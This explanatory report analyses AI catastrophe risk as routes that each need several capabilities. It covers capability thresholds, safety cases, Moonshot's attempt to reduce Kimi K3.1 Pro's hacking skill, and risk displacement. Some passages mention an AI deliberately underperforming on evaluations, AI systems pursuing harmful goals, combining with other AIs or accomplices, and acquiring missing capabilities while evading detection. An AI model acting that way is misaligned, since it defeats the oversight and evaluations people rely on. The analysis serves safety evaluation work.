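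The blocking set with the fewest capabilities doesn't always require the smallest total reduction. A system at level 8 in everything has all three routes open. Lowering planning to 5 and biology to 7 would close them, for a total reduction of four points. Lowering cyber, biology and persuasion to 7 would also close them, with a total reduction of only three points. The second option would also leave planning intact, which matters to a developer whose customers want AI that can carry out long tasks. In both cases, a gain of one point in any of the lowered capabilities would reopen a route, so a cautious developer would want a wider margin.

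### Removing one cause of a disease

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of disease with the same structure. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and calls each condition in the set a *component cause*. A disease can have several sufficient causes, just as a catastrophe can have several routes, and sufficient causes can share components.

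Blocking a component prevents every case that needs it, even if nobody knows what the other components are. For example, a person whose balance is poor after an old head injury might fall on an icy path and break a hip. A handrail might prevent that fall, although it would not improve the person's balance or prevent hip fractures that happen in other ways.

A few diseases have a cause that is present in every case. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* points out that no one can get tuberculosis without the bacterium, though the bacterium alone isn't enough. Smallpox also requires a particular virus, and it disappeared after mass vaccination. *Causal models in epidemiology* calls such cases exceptions. Heart attacks are more typical. According to *Educational note*, the causes in a younger woman might include smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man might have a heart attack without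 either. If no capability is on every route to catastrophe, AI risk is more like heart disease than smallpox, and no single measure will eliminate it.

In this model, the percentages of risk that different safeguards remove can also add up to more than 100. Rothman and Greenland give an example with invented rates of head and neck cancer, with 12 cases per 100,000 a year among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. Removing smoking would prevent 75 percent of the cases among people who do both, and removing alcohol would prevent 67 percent. The total is more than 100 percent because some cases need both causes, so removing either one would prevent them.

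On the invented menu, blocking planning and blocking persuasion each remove half of the risk, and blocking cyber and blocking biology each remove a quarter, so the four reductions add up to 150 percent. Two developers could each truthfully claim that their safeguard removes 60 percent of a risk, and the two safeguards together might still leave some of it.

Separate estimates can also understate the effect of blocking capabilities together. Blocking planning removes 50 percent of the risk and blocking biology removes 25 percent, but blocking both removes all of it, because some systems have more than one route open and closing only one doesn't stop them. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, call this redundancy. In their example, each component other than the one under study is present in 40 percent of people. Among people exposed to the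 component under study, 6.4 percent complete two sufficient causes if the two have nothing else in common, and 16 percent do if they share another component. Routes that share requirements are easier to block together, but a system that can take one of them is also more likely to be able to take another.

A safeguard can reduce risk without changing the AI. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability, but Rothman and Greenland note that a suitable diet prevents this without changing the person's genes. Similarly, Karnofsky (2024) suggests in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that strict enough controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might keep the risk from biological weapons low, whatever AI can do.

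### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

Developers sometimes need to argue that all the routes they know of are closed. They can do so in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and stresses that engineers should keep them up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

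The simplest kind of safety case for AI is an *inability argument*, in which the developer argues that a system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show what one might look like for cyberattacks. The developer divides the overall risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and each domain into *risk models*. A risk model specifies an attacker, a method and a target, for example a person with some technical knowledge who uses AI to find flaws in the computers that run a power grid. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real activity, and checks that the AI can't raise such a person to the level of a more skilled attacker. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument that a system stays below each of several capability limits.

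Goemans and colleagues recommend examining at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. If an AI can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. This reasoning works when the harder scenario needs everything the easier one needs, as the redundant Route 4 needed more of everything than Route 1. It doesn't work for Routes 1, 2 and 3, because each needs a capability that another doesn't need. An uneven system might fail a simple task in one field and pass a difficult one in another, so the developer has to check every route that isn't redundant.

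Checking a route can take fairly little work, because one missing capability is enough to close it. Karnofsky proposes starting from a *limit eval*, the hardest test that anyone could run in practice, such as having an AI guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators can then use any easier task that an AI would have to master first, since an AI that fails it should fail the full test too. This reasoning breaks down if the easier task only seems essential. Kimi K3, for example, completed a simulated network attack although it never reached the most serious level in tests of exploiting software flaws.

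Failing a test is also weak evidence that a system lacks a capability if the testers didn't draw out its best performance. Goemans and colleagues note that tools, software that lets a model act in many steps, and further training on relevant examples can improve results dramatically. A state might have better training examples than the testers, and a system might do badly on purpose. Developers also have a commercial incentive to choose tasks their model will fail.

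Even good evidence in each domain can leave considerable doubt about the overall argument. Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident in the inability argument for each of four domains. The chance that at least one argument is wrong is about 19 percent if the errors are independent, and could be between 5 and 20 percent if they aren't. The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities.

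They also ask whether a developer can know that its list of risk models is complete, and say this uncertainty is perhaps the main challenge for AI safety cases. Their partial answer for new kinds of cyberattack is to watch for them after release and take the system offline if necessary. They acknowledge that harm might occur before the developer can respond, and that a company may be reluctant to withdraw its own product. A company can't take an open model offline once people have downloaded it.

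Progress in AI has also made some inability arguments obsolete. Developers relied largely on these arguments in 2024, according to Goemans and colleagues. But GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated attack on a protected company network in all 12 runs, so developers can no longer argue that the strongest models are unable to do such things. They can instead argue that safeguards would stop the system (*control*) or that it would reliably choose not to cause harm (*trustworthiness*). Either control or trustworthiness can close a route even when a system has all the capabilities the route requires, but people can get around safeguards, and trustworthiness is much harder to test than inability.

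### A separate threshold for each danger

Developers generally divide the problem by subject. In their safety policies, they set capability thresholds in areas such as biology and cyberattacks and promise stronger protection when a model reaches one. Karnofsky quotes early versions, released between late 2023 and mid-2024. Google's covered models that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, and OpenAI's covered models that could help someone with basic training create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Anthropic's referred more broadly to a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, starting with biological weapons. The categories have since changed. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September.

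Karnofsky suggests six thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion, and one for AI that can do AI research. He suggests none specifically for long-horizon planning, although more routes may need it than any other capability.

Separate thresholds catch every dangerous system only if each route needs at least one capability at or above its threshold. Each route on the invented menu needs some capability at level 8, so an alarm that goes off whenever any capability reaches 8 would catch every dangerous system. It would also give many false alarms, since only about a quarter of the profiles that average 5 and set it off have an open route. But if the menu also had a route that needed moderate ability in many areas, such as level 6 in all four capabilities, a system with 6 in everything could take it without setting off the alarm.

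Real thresholds are better than this simple alarm, because some of them describe a whole task. An AI meets Karnofsky's threshold for basic chemical and biological weapons if it could advise a college-educated person with no relevant expertise well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. To do that, it would have to know the science, explain it clearly and correct mistakes over a long project. The threshold for finding software flaws is much narrower, and he accepts that a damaging cyberattack takes far more than a flaw and a way to exploit it.

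A threshold also has to give enough warning for the safeguards to be ready. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes making thresholds more practical by tracking abilities that come before the dangerous ones. The most useful early abilities to track would be those that lead to a capability that several routes need, because those routes could all open at once when a system gains it.

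### Making one model worse at hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried to weaken a single capability, hacking, by removing cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. It did so because it planned to let anyone download the model. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) connects the decision with growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

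| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking skill seems to depend heavily on general skills such as coding, which Moonshot did not want to remove. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5.

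Whether the cuts closed any route depends on the minimum score each route requires. If a route needs 50 percent on this test, the released model passes easily. The cuts would close a route only if its minimum lay between 81 and 90.5 percent. Nobody knows the minimums, so we can say only that the cuts made the model less likely to meet them.

Other open models limit the benefit too. An attacker who wants the model best at hacking could use DeepSeek's, so the cuts lowered the best available score between the two models only from 90.5 to 85.7 percent. But Moonshot's stated aim, according to Constantin, was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by this measure it succeeded.

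Meanwhile, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model, which was built by training Kimi K3 much further, improved in every domain. Its score on an internal test of long coding projects rose from about 56 to 61 percent. Long projects require planning and persistence, which many routes other than hacking would also need. A developer could therefore hold back one specialised skill while bringing the system closer to what several other routes require.

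Anyone who has the model can also train it further on the kind of material that Moonshot left out, which may restore some of the lost skill. Refusals might not prevent misuse either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop attacks without objecting.

### Does closing one route move the risk to others?

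Someone who finds one route closed may try another. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied international terrorism between 1968 and 1988. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger protection for American embassies reduced attacks on them but led to more assassinations.

Making one kind of ordinary crime harder often doesn't push it elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Crime moved to another place, time, target or method in 26 percent of the 574 comparisons they examined. In 27 percent, crime also fell where nobody had taken any measures. When crime moved to other places, the increase there was usually smaller than the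 original reduction.

One likely reason for the difference is determination. Many burglaries depend on an easy opportunity, and a burglar who finds a locked door may go home. A terrorist group with a fixed political aim has more reason to look for another method. People who intend a catastrophe and AI systems that pursue a harmful goal are probably more like the terrorists. A person who asks a chatbot for something dangerous out of curiosity or anger may be more like the burglar.

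Closing one route can reduce the risk from accidents more than the risk from a planner, because a planner can switch to another route. Suppose three routes are open, with chances of success of 30, 25 and 10 percent. A planner who can make only one attempt will choose the first, so closing it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 25 percent. If these are instead the chances of three independent accidents, the chance that at least one happens is about 53 percent, and preventing the most likely one lowers it to about 33 percent. That reduction is about 20 percentage points, four times the reduction against the planner.

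The planner's advantage depends on having only one attempt. If the planner could try the other routes in turn after a failure, the chance of success would also be about 53 percent, and closing the best route would lower it to 33 percent. Safeguards that prevent second attempts are therefore useful too. Closing a complete blocking set also helps, because it leaves the planner no other route to try.

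A safeguard can also add risk. Karnofsky points out that if developers generally forbid using AI for political persuasion, the people who still use it will be those willing to break the rules or steal a model, which could give them an unfair advantage in elections. Allowing everyone to use it might sometimes be safer, though that could also make it easier to turn money into political power.

### Does a closed route stay closed?

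A blocking set works only while its capabilities are missing from everything the system can draw on, including people, tools and other AI systems. For example, one system on the invented menu might have level 9 in cyber and biology and level 1 in persuasion and planning, while another has level 1 in cyber and biology, 7 in persuasion and 6 in planning. Neither has an open route alone. If they work together and each does what it is best at, their combined profile is 9, 9, 7 and 6, which opens Routes 1 and 2. A correct inability argument for each system would therefore not show that the pair was safe.

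People can fill gaps in the same way. Suppose a human accomplice can supply the planning for any route. Route 1 then requires only cyber from the AI, and Route 3 requires only persuasion. Of the three blocking sets, only the set of cyber and persuasion still closes every route, because the other two rely on the AI being unable to plan. A developer worried about misuse should therefore block capabilities that an accomplice would find hard to supply. Specialised knowledge may be one, since Karnofsky notes that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer of them would want to.

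An AI system might also acquire missing capabilities on its own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Intelligence amplification, the ability to improve AI, is the most worrying for a blocking set because a system could use it to gain the other five. A threshold for AI research therefore protects against more than one route. Once a system crosses it, inability arguments about its other capabilities may soon be out of date.

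Developers are also adding capabilities, whether or not any AI system seeks them. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that people wrongly expect AI to improve only at what it already does well. In 2021 AI could not do arithmetic reliably and could write only short pieces of code. By 2025 it could write code by itself, and by August 2026 it was settling century-old mathematical conjectures every week. The simplest extrapolation is that AI will soon learn to do things it does badly now. Karnofsky's *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) similarly warns policymakers that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations.

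This is a strong argument against treating a current weakness as a permanent safeguard. As the post acknowledges, the argument doesn't establish which skill will come next. Its evidence also comes mostly from tasks that computers can do and check, so a route that depends on laboratory skill might stay closed longer than one that needs only software.

Closing a route for a few years can still be worthwhile. *How many are affected?* discusses a hypothetical woman with a genetic deletion who developed liver cancer at the end of the fourth year of a study. Without the deletion, she would have developed it at the end of the eighth year from another set of causes. Removing the deletion would have prevented the cancer over six years but only delayed it over 12, giving her four more healthy years. If another route to catastrophe will open later, closing the first one gives people time to prepare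 for it.

Acquiring a missing capability also takes time and money, and someone may notice. A system that needs human help has to find people and win their cooperation, and any of them might report it. Training a better version of itself would take a great deal of computing power, which is expensive and hard to hide. Each additional missing capability adds to these obstacles. If each acquisition carries an independent 20 percent chance that someone detects and stops it, a system that lacks one capability succeeds 80 percent of the time, while one that lacks three succeeds 51 percent of the time. Blocking more than one capability on a route is therefore worthwhile, even though blocking one is enough to close it.

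AI may weaken these limits as it improves. Karnofsky suggests that a state with a secret weapons programme might find it easier and less risky to use AI than to recruit leading experts. Each specialist AI replaces is one fewer person who might refuse to help or might alert the authorities. And detection helps only if someone can act in time.
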